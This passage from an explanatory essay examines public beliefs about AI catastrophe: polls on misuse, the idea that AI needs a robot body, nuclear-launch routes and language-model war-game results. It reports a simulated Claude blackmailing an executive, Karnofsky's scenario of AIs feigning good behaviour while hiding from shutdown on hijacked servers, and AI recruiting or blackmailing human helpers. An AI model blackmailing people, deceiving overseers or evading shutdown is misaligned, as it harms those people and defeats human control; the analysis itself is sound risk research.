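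They recruited Americans without a computer science background through Prolific between January and May 2026. Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages taken from three published articles. Some read about large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and others about the recommendation systems that suggest films or products. For each subject, the researchers wrote two versions with the same facts. In one version, nobody understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do"; in the other, nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". The versions that made AI sound human also tended to present it as the one acting, while the plain versions presented it as a tool that people use, which is close to the difference between the two blackouts.

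A fifth group read unedited articles about the dangers of AI. The researchers kept the 815 of 900 participants who correctly answered at least seven of nine questions about what they had read.

To measure blame, Hou and colleagues gave participants six short stories before the reading and six different ones after it. In one, a restaurant's chatbot gives wrong information about allergies and a customer has a life-threatening reaction. In another, a student copies a wrong answer from an AI system into his maths homework. For each story, participants ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI system from most responsible (1) to least responsible (3), with no ties.

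Before the reading, people tended to blame the user most and the AI system least, with average ranks across all five groups of about 1.8 for the user, 2.0 for the developer or deployer and 2.2 for the AI. The order was the same in every group, but the differences were modest, since random ranking would give each party an average of 2.0. If everyone had ranked the AI last, its average would have been 3.0, so an average of 2.2 means that participants placed it above at least one of the human parties in about two-fifths of their rankings or more. This suggests that many people are willing to hold an AI system more responsible than a company or its customer, at least when a survey lists it as an option.

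The wording made almost no difference to how responsible people held the AI. On a scale from one to three, where a higher rank means less responsibility, the AI's average rank rose by 0.01 among people who read the human-sounding texts and by about 0.02 among those who read the plain texts. The gap is in the direction the critics would expect, but it is only about 0.01 of a rank.

A small difference may mean that there is no effect or that the study was too small to find one. To help distinguish these, Hou and colleagues calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. For the AI's responsibility, the Bayes factor was about 7 in favour of no effect, meaning the results were about seven times as probable if wording had no effect as if it had an effect of roughly the size the researchers had considered plausible. The figures for the user and the developer were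 between 6 and 7. The researchers count anything above 3 as moderate evidence. For language models alone, the evidence on the user and on the AI was too weak to support either conclusion.

The articles about danger had much clearer effects. They included a simulation by the AI company Anthropic in which its model Claude threatened to reveal an executive's affair. Readers became more pessimistic about AI's effect on society and trusted safety testing less. However, there was moderate evidence that the articles did not change how much readers blamed users or developers. Readers blamed the AI system slightly more (its average rank went from 2.24 to 2.17), but with only 97 people in the group, this could easily be chance.

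The study measured the effect of one reading session, and years of headlines about programs that "want" things could have a larger effect. The stories are also mostly about mistakes. One of the first six involves clear misuse, a person who deliberately runs a disinformation campaign, and none of the twelve has an AI system acting on its own. In several stories it is hard to tell who the "user" is. For example, the restaurant both uses and deploys the chatbot, so someone who blamed the restaurant could have ranked either the user or the deployer first.

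Even with better stories, a ranking of responsibility would not show what people think causes harm. If a man leaves his gate open and his dog bites the postman, the dog causes the injury, but most people hold the owner responsible because he knew about the dog and could have shut the gate. Responsibility depends on what someone knew and what they could have done. It also depends on whether it makes sense to demand an explanation or compensation from them, and neither a dog nor an AI agent can pay compensation.

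In the blackout with the skipped test, one person could consistently say that the agent caused the disaster and that the managers are responsible for it. She might answer "agents" when Quinnipiac asks which worries her more, yet put the agent last when Hou and colleagues ask her to rank the parties. AI's low ranking in the experiment is therefore poor evidence that people think AI cannot act on its own.

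### Why misuse worries people more

The simplest explanation is that people already know of terrorists, hackers and hostile governments, and know roughly what they want, so it takes little imagination to picture them using AI. A program that causes a disaster while trying to make money for its owner is a stranger idea, and until recently people had met it mainly in films. The attention to foreign countries in the CBS poll fits this explanation, but neither September poll tests it. Researchers could test it by describing a real break-in by an AI agent to a random half of their sample and checking whether that half was more likely to choose autonomous agents.

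Distrust of the people who run AI companies may also contribute. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% had little or no trust in them, including 45% who had none. A CBS News (2026) poll of 2,064 adults in May found that large majorities thought AI companies were encouraging people to use AI so that the companies could gain power and replace human workers. Someone who believes that may well think of these companies when a pollster mentions humans using AI to do harm.

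But distrust could just as easily push people toward the other answer. A person who thinks company leaders are greedy might expect them to skip safety tests and release an agent they can't control. To find out which way distrust pushes people, Quinnipiac could compare the choices of people who trust AI leaders with those of people who don't. It reports totals for the whole public on these two questions, and those totals can't show a connection between them.

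A third possibility is that many people doubt software can have aims. They may assume that a program only does what someone tells it to do, so a person must be behind any attack. The language experiment comes closest to testing this idea, and it offers little support. Participants were already fairly willing to blame AI, and describing it as something that thinks and acts made almost no difference to how much they blamed it. But the texts may not have changed what anyone believed about AI. When participants described a chatbot conversation in their own words, those who had read the versions describing AI in human terms did not clearly use more of those terms than the others. A proper test would ask people directly whether an AI system could pursue a goal that nobody gave it, and compare their answers with whether they fear human misuse or AI acting on its own more.

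The phrase "autonomous AI agents" could also have contributed to the gap in the Quinnipiac poll. A person hearing this technical term for the first time over the phone might choose the other option because it was easier to understand. This probably explains some of the gap but not all of it, because CBS used plainer words to ask about AI acting on its own, and misuse still came out ahead.

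## Robot uprisings and the belief that AI needs a body

The most familiar picture of AI acting on its own involves robots. Companies or armies build large numbers of machines that can walk, lift and shoot. An AI system gets control of them because their owners put it in charge or because it breaks into their software. Later it turns on people, perhaps because they tried to switch it off. The robots attack everywhere at once, and they win because they are stronger than people, don't sleep and are easy to replace.

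Robot uprising stories make it clear how people lose, since anyone can see why an unarmed family couldn't defeat a machine with a gun. But they rarely explain why the AI turns on people, or why the engineers who looked after the robots noticed nothing beforehand.

Companies are already building humanoid robots, and those that focus on them had raised about $10.8 billion by mid-2026, according to the Physical AI Safety Institute's *The Case for Physical AI Safety* (2026). In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate with Lee, Ajeya Cotra of the AI testing organization METR says she believes manufacturers are producing thousands or tens of thousands of these robots, but she accepts that they aren't very useful yet.

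### The body assumption as an argument

The body assumption is the belief that AI cannot cause physical catastrophe unless it has a robot body. People seldom spell it out, but as an argument it would go roughly like this:

1. Physical harm needs physical action.
2. Software cannot act physically.
3. So AI without robots cannot cause a physical catastrophe, and people can switch it off or ignore it.

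The first premise is hard to dispute. Even a famine needs something physical to go wrong, such as crops failing or trucks not running.

The second premise is true if it means only that software has no body of its own. But the argument works only if software also can't get people or machines to act for it, which is a much bigger claim and a doubtful one. A general, for example, can start a war from his desk by ordering other people to fight.

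Whether people can switch off an AI has little to do with whether it has a body. To switch off a dangerous program, people have to know that it is dangerous, find every computer it is running on and agree to turn them off. A robot also has an off switch, but in the films people have trouble getting close enough to press it.

Some people who assume AI needs a body to cause catastrophe are very worried, even though the assumption sounds reassuring. Butler argues in *Why Embodied AI Is the Red Line We Cannot Cross* that people will lose control of the world if an advanced AI can move about in it, so they must never give it a body. Someone who shares his belief but thinks useful robots are a century away might not be worried at all. A poll about worry therefore can't show who holds the assumption.

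### How often people think of robots

The best-known evidence that people connect AI with robots comes from *Scary Robots*, a 2019 paper in which Cave, Coughlan and Dihal reported an online survey of 1,078 people, weighted to represent the UK population. The researchers asked everyone who had heard of AI how they would describe it to a friend. Of the 622 who answered, 156 (25%) mentioned robots, and 42% gave what the researchers considered a plausible definition, in which computers did things such as learning or making decisions.

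The paper's summary says that 25% "thought it meant robots", which slightly overstates the data, because someone who wrote "the brain inside a robot" would have mentioned robots without confusing the two. The 622 people who described AI also exclude those who had never heard of it and those who chose not to answer. The 156 who mentioned robots are about 14% of the whole sample, though some of those who gave no description might have mentioned robots too.

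Respondents mentioned films less often than one might expect. A respondent to the AP-NORC poll of October 2026 cited *Terminator*. In the British survey, only 14 people mentioned any fiction, and only two of them named *The Terminator*.

Cave and his colleagues also asked survey respondents about eight common stories about AI. In one, which they called "Uprising", "AI might enable computers to become more powerful than us." Of the respondents, 44% had heard this story, 45% were concerned about it and 7% were excited by it. While 30% thought it likely to come true and 16% thought it unlikely, the rest were somewhere in between.

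Despite the name, these figures don't measure belief in a robot uprising. The sentence mentions computers rather than robots and describes no attack, and respondents read it after seeing a definition of AI as computer systems. Someone who thought it likely could have been picturing an army of machines, or a stock market that no human trader understands any more.

GovAI's *General attitudes toward AI* describes an experiment that Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe ran in 2018. They showed each of 2,000 Americans one of four terms, chosen at random: artificial intelligence, automation, machine learning or robotics. They then asked each person which of ten technologies used it. All ten used AI or machine learning.

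| Technology | Share of those shown "artificial intelligence" who said it used AI |
|---|---|
| Social robots | 64% |
| Virtual assistants, such as Siri | 63% |
| Driverless cars and trucks | 56% |
| Smart speakers | 55% |
| Drones without a human controller | 54% |
| Google Search, Google Translate, Facebook photo tagging, Netflix or Amazon recommendations | Less than half for each |

Respondents recognized a robot as AI most often, but it was only one point ahead of a virtual assistant, which has a voice but no body. Most people evidently didn't think AI needed a body. Most recognized technologies that talk or move by themselves, but not those that work out of sight inside a website. They may have been looking for something that behaves a bit like a person or an animal. GovAI mentions another possible explanation, that people stop calling a technology AI once it becomes commonplace.

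GovAI's *Appendix C* shows that the term people saw affected their answers for nine of the ten technologies, all but social robots. Among people shown "robotics", 62% said social robots used it, almost the same as the 64% among those shown "AI". The 62% is surprisingly far from 100%, since a robot uses robotics by definition. Zhang and Dafoe found that people who rushed through the survey or took a very long time were more likely to miss such obvious answers. All the percentages in the table are therefore probably too low, and an unticked box is weak evidence of what a person believes.

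In the same survey, Zhang and Dafoe asked whether AI, robots, or both required careful management, again choosing among the three wordings at random. About 82% agreed, and the wording made no detectable difference. People may think of AI and robots as much the same thing, or they may just agree that any powerful technology needs care.

YouGov came close to repeating the main experiment in August 2023, with two polls of 1,000 US adult citizens each. In one, 76% said that a chatbot answering customers' questions was an example of AI, and 69% said the same of a self-driving car. The second figure is well above the 56% in the table, but people tend to say yes more often when a survey asks about each item separately than when they tick boxes on a list, so opinion may not have changed. The other poll asked which of ten options came to mind first when people thought of AI. The most common answer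 was robotic automation systems, at 20%, followed by tools that generate text, at 13%. People aged 45 and over were the most likely to think of robots.

The newest figures come from Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). In February 2026, Pew asked 5,119 US adults to name, in their own words, the first technology that came to mind when they thought of AI. Chatbots were the most common answer at 29%, while robots and science fiction together made up 8%. Some people in that 8% may not have pictured a robot, because the films they named included *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The AI in that film is a spaceship's computer that kills most of the crew by controlling the ship's equipment.

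Chatbots are probably replacing robots to some extent in how people picture AI, because many people now have a real AI system to think of. But the 25%, 20% and 8% figures are not directly comparable, because the surveys covered two countries and asked three different questions. People could mention several things when describing AI to a friend, while Pew asked only for the first technology they thought of.

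None of these questions asked about catastrophe, either. Someone who thinks of ChatGPT when they hear "AI" may still think of the Terminator when they hear "AI catastrophe", because ChatGPT doesn't seem capable of winning a war. Polls about extinction could have shown whether people picture robots, but YouGov listed "robots / artificial intelligence" as a single answer, and Elsey and Moss coded the two together.

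*Self-driving cars or predictive policing* (Rodriguez, 2017) describes a survey for the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences. Britons were more scared of AI in household devices and self-driving cars than of AI that predicted crimes or diagnosed diseases, which hints that having a body may make AI more frightening. This seems reasonable, because a car can physically injure people. The survey doesn't show that people think AI without a body is harmless.

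*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, by Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, describes an experiment in a nationally representative US online survey. Participants saw pictures of virtual assistants, personal robots or menacing AIs from films, or no picture at all. The pictures alone did not change support for developing, funding or banning AI, but they did affect opinion in combination with the text beside them. Most people already know what a killer robot looks like, so another picture may have added little.

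### How often people say that AI needs a body

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other risks like pandemics and nuclear war. For *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, Rethink Priorities asked 1,101 Americans whether they agreed with the statement and why. It sorted the reasons given by the 342 who disagreed into categories, sometimes placing one answer in several.

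| Reason for disagreeing | Share of the 342 |
|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will keep AI under control | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of causing such harm | 5.0% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |
| AI is not physical | 0.6% |

The 0.6% represents two people. One thought AI could take over only if somebody gave it "a physical presence". The other didn't see why AI would want people extinct, or how it could kill them "without a physical body". The "not capable" answers mostly concerned intelligence, consciousness or emotion, so they add little to the count.

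Two people out of 342 is very few, even in a sample that the researchers didn't weight to match the population. This shows that people seldom object, unprompted, that AI would need a body, though far more of them may believe it.

One reason is that the researchers coded only what people explicitly wrote. One respondent didn't understand why nobody could just shut off the computer running a dangerous AI, which is part of what the body assumption implies. The researchers put this answer in the "control" category. Another respondent called AI a tool that could do harm, but not "physical harm or extinction", and that answer appears among those denying extinction. With a looser codebook, the researchers might have counted both answers as signs of the assumption.

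People also tend to leave out whatever seems obvious to them. A man who isn't worried about floods may explain that he lives on a hill without adding that water runs downhill, though his answer depends on it. Someone who writes that AI won't cause extinction may be relying on the unstated assumption that AI needs a body, or on something else.

The wording of the statement probably mattered too. It mentions pandemics and nuclear war, so the easiest way to disagree was to say that those were worse, and many people did. Bodies come up more often among readers of Holden Karnofsky, who has written at length about the risks of AI. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, he argues that AI systems could defeat humanity in a literal fight, and he lists "How can AIs be dangerous without bodies?" among the most common objections he hears. His readers are hardly typical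 of the public, but they are responding to a claim about a fight, so it is natural for them to ask what the AI would fight with.

The researchers also left out everyone who agreed with the statement. A person with Butler's views might well agree with it, because Butler expects companies to build the robots he thinks AI needs.

### Picturing robots and thinking them necessary

A person can picture robots whenever AI catastrophe comes up and still accept, if asked, that an AI system could cause one without them. Similarly, many people asked to imagine a burglary will picture a man in a mask, though few believe that burglars need masks. None of the surveys above can distinguish picturing robots from believing that AI needs them to cause a catastrophe.

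A survey could test whether people believe AI needs a body to cause a catastrophe. Respondents would first describe in their own words how an AI catastrophe might happen. A random half would then answer the question, "Could an AI system cause the deaths of millions of people without anyone intending it to?" The other half would first read, "Imagine a world that has computers, AI and the internet, but no robots, drones or driverless vehicles," and then answer the same question about that world. Everyone could answer yes, no or not sure, and would then explain why.

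Suppose 50% said yes in the first half and 30% in the second. The 20-point gap would be a rough estimate of how many people think AI could cause such a catastrophe, but only with robots. Most of the 70% who didn't say yes in the second half would have other doubts, since 50% didn't say yes even when robots were allowed. A pollster who asked only about the world without robots would miss this, and might report that 70% of the public thinks AI needs a body.

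The opening description would then show what people pictured. Someone who described an army of robots but said yes to the question about a world without them pictures robots but doesn't think they are necessary. The estimate would still miss people who think AI needs a body but doubt that even an AI with robots could kill millions, though their explanations might reveal some of them.

### How software could cause physical harm

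Specialists who worry about AI mostly accept that physical harm needs physical action, but they reject the claim that software can't cause that action. Computers already control power stations, water pumps and hospital equipment, so a program that gets into those computers can cause physical harm without a robot. Ignoring the program doesn't help once it is inside. In the invented case of the trading firm, the agent caused its blackout this way. In 2026, real AI agents broke into other organizations' computers, which did harm without a body but fell far short of a catastrophe.

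Software can also act through people. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make this case in *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They point out that an AI system in contact with users can get them to help by paying, blackmailing or tricking them, or simply by asking. They compare such a system to crime bosses who ran their empires from prison.

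The comparison to an imprisoned crime boss is a good answer to the claim that confinement makes someone harmless, but a crime boss usually has loyal followers before he goes to prison. An AI system would have to find its own. Yudkowsky and Soares offer some evidence that this might be easier than it sounds. When OpenAI switched off a flattering version of ChatGPT, users protested in large numbers. Another language model caused hundreds of people to turn up for a Halloween parade that didn't exist. These cases show that software can accidentally influence what people do. But complaining to a company or walking to a parade takes little effort, and persuading someone to help with an attack would be much harder, at least if they knew what they were helping with.

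Karnofsky's case rests on numbers. He imagines an AI system that can do anything a person working remotely from a computer can do, and asks how many copies its makers could run. Training such a system takes far more computing than running it. He assumes that training would take about 10³⁰ calculations and that one copy would need about 10¹⁴ calculations a second:

10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years

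The computers that trained the system could therefore run about 300 million copies of it for a year. Karnofsky estimates that this is over a hundred times the number of people in the US armed forces, including reserves. The inputs to this calculation come from an earlier report by Cotra and are very uncertain. If each copy needed a hundred times as much computing power, the same computers could run three million copies, which is still a lot of skilled workers.

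These copies could earn money through research or by trading on financial markets, and spend it on more computers. They could also recruit human allies and operate robots or weapons remotely. Karnofsky asks readers to imagine an enormous and growing population of highly skilled people on another planet, trying to bring down civilization over the internet. He thinks we would be right to worry about them even though they could not physically reach us.

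But nobody on Earth could switch off the other planet, whereas an AI system runs on servers in buildings that people own and can reach. The comparison therefore doesn't address the belief that people could switch the AI off. Karnofsky discusses this separately. He agrees that if the danger became obvious, people could attack or shut down the places where most of the servers are, so he argues that AI systems would behave well while they looked for somewhere safe from shutdown. Human allies might rent servers for them, which would officially be human property and hard for the authorities to spot. Or the systems might find security holes in a company's own servers and use the machines in secret, while the company saw only signs of useful work.

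Each of these steps is possible, and people have done most of them to one another. It is less clear that they would all succeed in a row without anyone noticing, and Karnofsky calls his account speculative. He also assumes that the AI systems want to overthrow humanity and cooperate to do it, and leaves their reasons to other posts. His argument is a good answer to the belief that AI needs a body, but only a partial answer to doubts about the whole scenario.

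Robots do appear in some of these accounts, though usually late. In one ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a research group in California, people ignore the warnings about AI. According to Prospect, the AI in that ending kills most people with a biological weapon, and armed drones then kill the survivors. In the usual robot story the machines do all the killing, so someone who has only that story in mind would watch for a robot army and miss the biological weapon.

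### What AI would still need people for

A sceptic can accept all of this and still think that bodies matter. Suppose an AI system did kill nearly everyone with a virus. Its computers would need electricity, the power stations would need repairs, and eventually the chips would wear out. Without people or very good robots to do the work, the AI would soon stop running.

Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*, develops this answer in his debate with Cotra about what she calls self-sufficient AI, meaning AI systems with enough factories, mines, power plants and robots to keep running and growing if every human died. Cotra thinks such systems will more likely than not exist within ten years. Lee puts the chance at less than 10% within twenty years, and his median estimate is fifty years.

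He gives several reasons. Today's robots can't match the human hand, which is full of touch sensors and can pick up an egg without crushing it. Robots also break down, and one whose elbow motor fails after a week can't replace a human body that can work for decades and heal its own cuts. And much of the work that keeps an economy going is scattered around the world, so when machinery jams at a mine in Chile, someone has to be there.

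Lee also doubts that AI systems would know enough. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left behind the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers know things about particular machines that nobody has written down. Constantin expects the industry to create real minds sooner or later, but in *Rethinking AI* she is sceptical for a similar reason. She thinks mastery of the physical world has to come from interacting with it.

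The same point counts against one of Yudkowsky and Soares's boldest claims, that a superintelligent AI might need only a couple of assistants with access to a biology laboratory. Laboratory work also depends on skills that are hard to write down. An AI system could excel at designing a virus and still be unable to produce it because its assistants repeatedly contaminate the samples.

Cotra thinks software limits robots more than their bodies do, so better AI would make the existing bodies more useful. She expects companies to train AI systems on the unwritten knowledge of factory workers, because automating that work would be very profitable. She also expects future systems to be better at learning unfamiliar tasks by reading, experimenting and making mistakes. These systems might skip ordinary robots and develop tiny machines based partly on biology. Lee doesn't rule this out, but he thinks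 it could take decades.

Lee's examples of slow progress are real. Six years after he wrote that delivery robots seemed about to be everywhere, they still weren't. But he attributes some of the delay to thin profits and, for driverless taxis, to the time it takes to get official approval, neither of which would hold back an AI system that had already taken over. His case is stronger when he points to broken motors and missing knowledge, which would still hold back such a system.

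Even if Lee is right about the robots, his argument rules out only some catastrophes. Cotra agrees that AI systems would seem to need to be self-sufficient to kill everyone, at least if they wanted to survive afterward. An AI system that planned ahead would therefore have a reason to keep people alive for as long as it needed them, but a system that didn't plan that far ahead could still cause a catastrophe. For example, thousands of people died in the blackout even though the trading firm's agent wasn't trying to outlive anyone.

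An AI system might not need robots to stay in control either, because people could do its physical work. Lee thinks an AI could in theory run a society this way at least a decade before robots could replace people, with workers wearing cameras and taking orders through earpieces. He hopes they would refuse. He also thinks it would take tens of millions of workers, while Cotra finds it plausible that a few thousand could be enough if robots did most of the work. Threats or bribes might be enough to control a few thousand people, whereas tens of millions are hard to coerce, though governments have done it. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on the work of tens of millions of people, and she would like someone to work out the real number and track how fast it falls.

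## AI launching nuclear weapons

An AI that could fire nuclear missiles would be using weapons governments have already built, so it would not need an army of robots. "AI launches nuclear weapons" can mean at least four things. A government might put an AI in charge of its missiles, or the AI might break into the systems that launch them. The AI might also give a false warning that leads a president to fire, or trick two countries into a war. Different people have to fail in each case, so a safeguard that prevents a break-in may not protect against a false warning.

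### Four routes to a launch

A government that feared a surprise attack might give an AI system the authority to fire, so that killing the country's leaders would not prevent retaliation. The system might later fire when it shouldn't, perhaps because it mistakes a satellite launch for an attack. This would lead to catastrophe if its designers had missed the fault and nobody cancelled the order in time. The *Terminator* story begins with such a handover, to an AI called Skynet. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, the former US official Pranay Vaddi mentions both Skynet and a real system, Dead Hand (or Perimeter), which the Soviets built so that they could strike back even after an attack had killed their leaders. By most accounts, the handover was not quite complete, because a few officers in a bunker still had to take the last step.

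An AI might try to launch nuclear weapons by hacking into launch systems, even if no government trusted it with them. According to the *Cyber-Nuclear Fact Sheet* (2022) from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit, hackers could target warheads, the technology that controls them and the systems that detect incoming attacks. The AI would also need valid launch codes, and in many cases it would have to fool the crews who carry out the order. In the 1983 film *WarGames*, a military computer tries to work out the codes by itself. The AI agents that broke into organizations' computers in 2026 had far easier targets than nuclear launch systems.

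If the AI only gives a warning or advice, a person still decides to fire. A mistaken launch would then require the AI to be wrong, officers to pass on its conclusion, and the leader to believe it before anyone finds the mistake. This has nearly happened without AI. In 1979, American screens showed a massive Soviet attack because data from a training exercise had got into the live warning system. In 1983, Soviet satellites falsely indicated an American missile attack after detecting sunlight reflected from clouds. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm. In *WarGames*, too, a computer shows officers a Soviet attack that exists only in a simulation.

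An AI could also start a nuclear war without access to any nuclear system. It might forge a recording of one president ordering an invasion, or disable a country's satellites and leave evidence that points to a rival. This would work only if intelligence agencies missed the deception and leaders on both sides kept escalating. Human villains try this in films such as the James Bond film *Tomorrow Never Dies*, in which a media owner tries to start a war between Britain and China. In *Terminator 2*, Skynet also provokes a nuclear war, firing at Russia because it expects the Russian counterattack to kill its enemies at home.

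### How many people picture it

Nuclear war tops public lists of extinction causes, but that doesn't show people expect AI to start one. On the August 2025 list in YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), nuclear war (picked by 55%) and robots or AI (16%) were separate options. People could pick both, but YouGov doesn't report how many did. At most 16% picked both, and some of them presumably had two unrelated dangers in mind.

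The same poll asked what effect AI had had on international peace and security. 36% said it was negative, 14% said positive, 28% saw no real impact and 23% didn't know. For job security, 58% said the effect was negative. People therefore seem to associate AI with unemployment more often than with war. But the question was about effects so far, so someone who expects AI to start a nuclear war could truthfully answer that it has had no impact.

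Elsey and Moss checked whether people in their British free-text survey tended to name particular causes together. Each person had only three spaces, so naming one cause left less room for others, which by itself would make any two causes appear together less often. To reduce this effect, the researchers transformed the answers of the 1,302 people who had named exactly three causes. They also accounted for it by comparing the real pairings with those that arose by chance in 1,000 shuffled versions of the data.

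Elsey and Moss do not single out a link between naming AI and naming nuclear weapons. People who named nuclear weapons were more likely to also name asteroids and other cosmic events, and Elsey and Moss speculate that such people think of tangible, dramatic ends. They caution against making too much of any of these pairings.

The analysis could easily have missed a connection between naming AI and naming nuclear weapons. Only about 130 people named AI, so chance alone could have moved the share who also named nuclear weapons by about eight percentage points in either direction. A more basic problem is that someone who imagines AI firing the missiles is thinking of one event, so she might write "AI" in one space and use the others for climate change and a pandemic.

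YouGov's April 2023 poll also hints that fears of AI and of nuclear weapons are mostly separate. Among people who used AI tools somewhat or very often, 63% were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. But the two groups were almost equally concerned about nuclear weapons, at 70% and 69%. If the AI users' extra concern had been about AI starting a nuclear war, more of them might have been concerned about nuclear weapons too, though many may have been worried about those anyway.

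None of these surveys asked whether or how AI would start a nuclear war. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites experimental work by Schwartz and Horowitz, including survey experiments on how people perceive AI in nuclear settings. That work suggests that a nuclear threat may be more believable when an automated system backs it, because humans have less control. This bears on whether people think a machine would carry out a threat, but it doesn't show how many expect a government to build such a machine, or how many think of one when they hear about AI catastrophe.

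### Whether a nuclear war would kill everyone

In 2025 RAND, an American research organization known for its Cold War work on nuclear strategy, published a report called *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Its lead author, Michael Vermeer, explains the reasoning in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He and two colleagues began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it. They considered only whether an AI would be able to kill everyone and set aside whether it would try.

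Vermeer and his colleagues concluded that an AI probably couldn't cause human extinction with nuclear weapons, even if it somehow launched all of the more than 12,000 warheads in the world. People are too numerous and too spread out for the explosions to reach all of them. Even if the AI aimed at the places with the most to burn, the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs. There are also too few warheads to contaminate all usable farmland with radiation. Some people would probably survive and might rebuild the population, though Vermeer accepts that such a war would be cataclysmic.

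The team found engineered diseases and extremely powerful greenhouse gases more plausible as means of extinction than nuclear weapons. Whatever the means, an AI would have to adopt extinction as a goal, gain control of the necessary physical systems (such as those that launch missiles), and get people to help while hiding what it was doing. It would also have to keep running without people, because it would need to hunt down the survivors after society had collapsed. A nuclear war would make it harder for the AI to keep running by destroying power stations and factories it relied on.

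Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* replies that an AI in control of the world would not need to hurry. The AI could order some people to kill others, or trick a few into building weapons. This is a fair objection to treating the survivors of one attack as safe. But it assumes that the AI is already in control, and a nuclear war might destroy most of what the AI would control.

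Vermeer says that none of his team's extinction scenarios could happen by accident. An ordinary nuclear war could, and it requires none of the four things he lists. For example, a faulty warning program could start a war without having a goal of killing anyone or needing to survive afterward.

### Why specialists worry more about warnings and advice

Many nuclear specialists pay less attention to AI taking control of the missiles than to people making a terrible decision with its help. A 2018 Government Executive report on workshops RAND held the year before describes several worrying scenarios, including one in which a commander launches a strike on the advice of an AI assistant that has received wrong information. War on the Rocks' *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2024) argues more bluntly that avoiding a Skynet takeover does little to reduce the real risk of an unintended launch.

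A false warning could lead to a nuclear launch after one ordinary error, if a few people believed it. Much more would have to go wrong for an AI to seize the missiles, because it would have to defeat codes, guarded networks and trained crews.

Even without AI, a president may have only minutes to decide how to respond to a nuclear attack. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and officers use part of that time to detect it and check the report. AI could leave more time to think by sorting the data faster, but it could also lead countries to act sooner. The experts at RAND's workshops thought AI might become good enough at finding an enemy's nuclear weapons to make countries fear for their own. A government that expects to lose its missiles in a first strike has a reason to fire them early.

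Misplaced trust in an AI warning system can come partly from misreading its accuracy. Suppose a system never misses a real attack but gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000, and a real attack comes on one day in a million. Over a million days, the system will give about 100 false alarms and one real one, so the chance that any given alarm is real is about 1%. Yet the manufacturer could truthfully call the system 99.99% accurate, and a president might take that figure as the chance that the attack is real.

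In a severe crisis, a real attack might come on one day in a thousand. The same alarm would then be right about 91% of the time. Even a careful president would have good reason to believe it, which is why a false alarm is most dangerous in a severe crisis.

Keeping a person in charge of nuclear launches doesn't remove the risk if that person can't check the machine's warnings. In 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov doubted a computer warning of an American attack partly because it reported only five missiles, and he thought a real attack would involve far more. A modern AI system might have added a plausible-sounding explanation of why an attacker would start with five, which could have made the false warning more convincing.

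The specialists writing in War on the Rocks want governments to set a maximum acceptable probability of accidental launch and show that their systems, including any AI, stay below it. Regulators already take a similar approach to nuclear power stations. But no accidental launch has ever happened, so any estimate of its probability would depend heavily on assumptions.

AI used outside the nuclear forces could also influence a nuclear decision. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (War on the Rocks, 2026), Paul Scharre and Michael Depp say that the US Defense Department is giving AI in nuclear operations a lower priority than uses such as planning and intelligence analysis. The department has already used AI this way in operations in Iran. If a conventional war began to turn nuclear, AI analysis could shape what the president believed about the enemy.

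### What language models do in simulated crises

Payne, a researcher at King's College London, had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 two-player games, with a total of 329 turns. In each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced what they intended to do and then chose what they would actually do. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To imitate accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one and told only that model.

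| Model | Nuclear signaling, such as alerts | Use of tactical nuclear weapons | Threat of a strategic strike | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The percentages are shares of the games each model played. GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times because an accident escalated a less extreme choice. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once. Eight of the options were concessions, and no model ever chose one.

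GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of games without a deadline and in every game with one. The deadlines were part of particular scenarios, so Payne can't completely separate their effect from that of other details in those scenarios.

In 95% of the simulated crises, both sides engaged in nuclear signaling, such as putting forces on alert. Pravda.Ru's *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI* describes this as models resorting to "nuclear blackmail or escalation," which sounds much closer to war.

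Models showed much more restraint in another experiment. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to recommend what to do in 151 situations, 76 of them about how far to escalate a crisis. They asked each model every question five times, with the options in random order, and collected about 380,000 answers. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2% of its answers on escalation. Threats were more common, at 8% to 22%.

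Part of the gap between the experiments arises because Payne's games gave models more chances to use nuclear weapons, lasting about 16 turns on average. A model with a 2% chance of using them on each turn would do so at least once in about 27% of such games, which is still far below the 64% to 86% in the table. Both experiments included GPT-5.2, so the choice of models can't explain all of the difference either. The most likely explanation is that Payne's models were trying to win a contest, while Jensen and colleagues asked for advice on a single situation.

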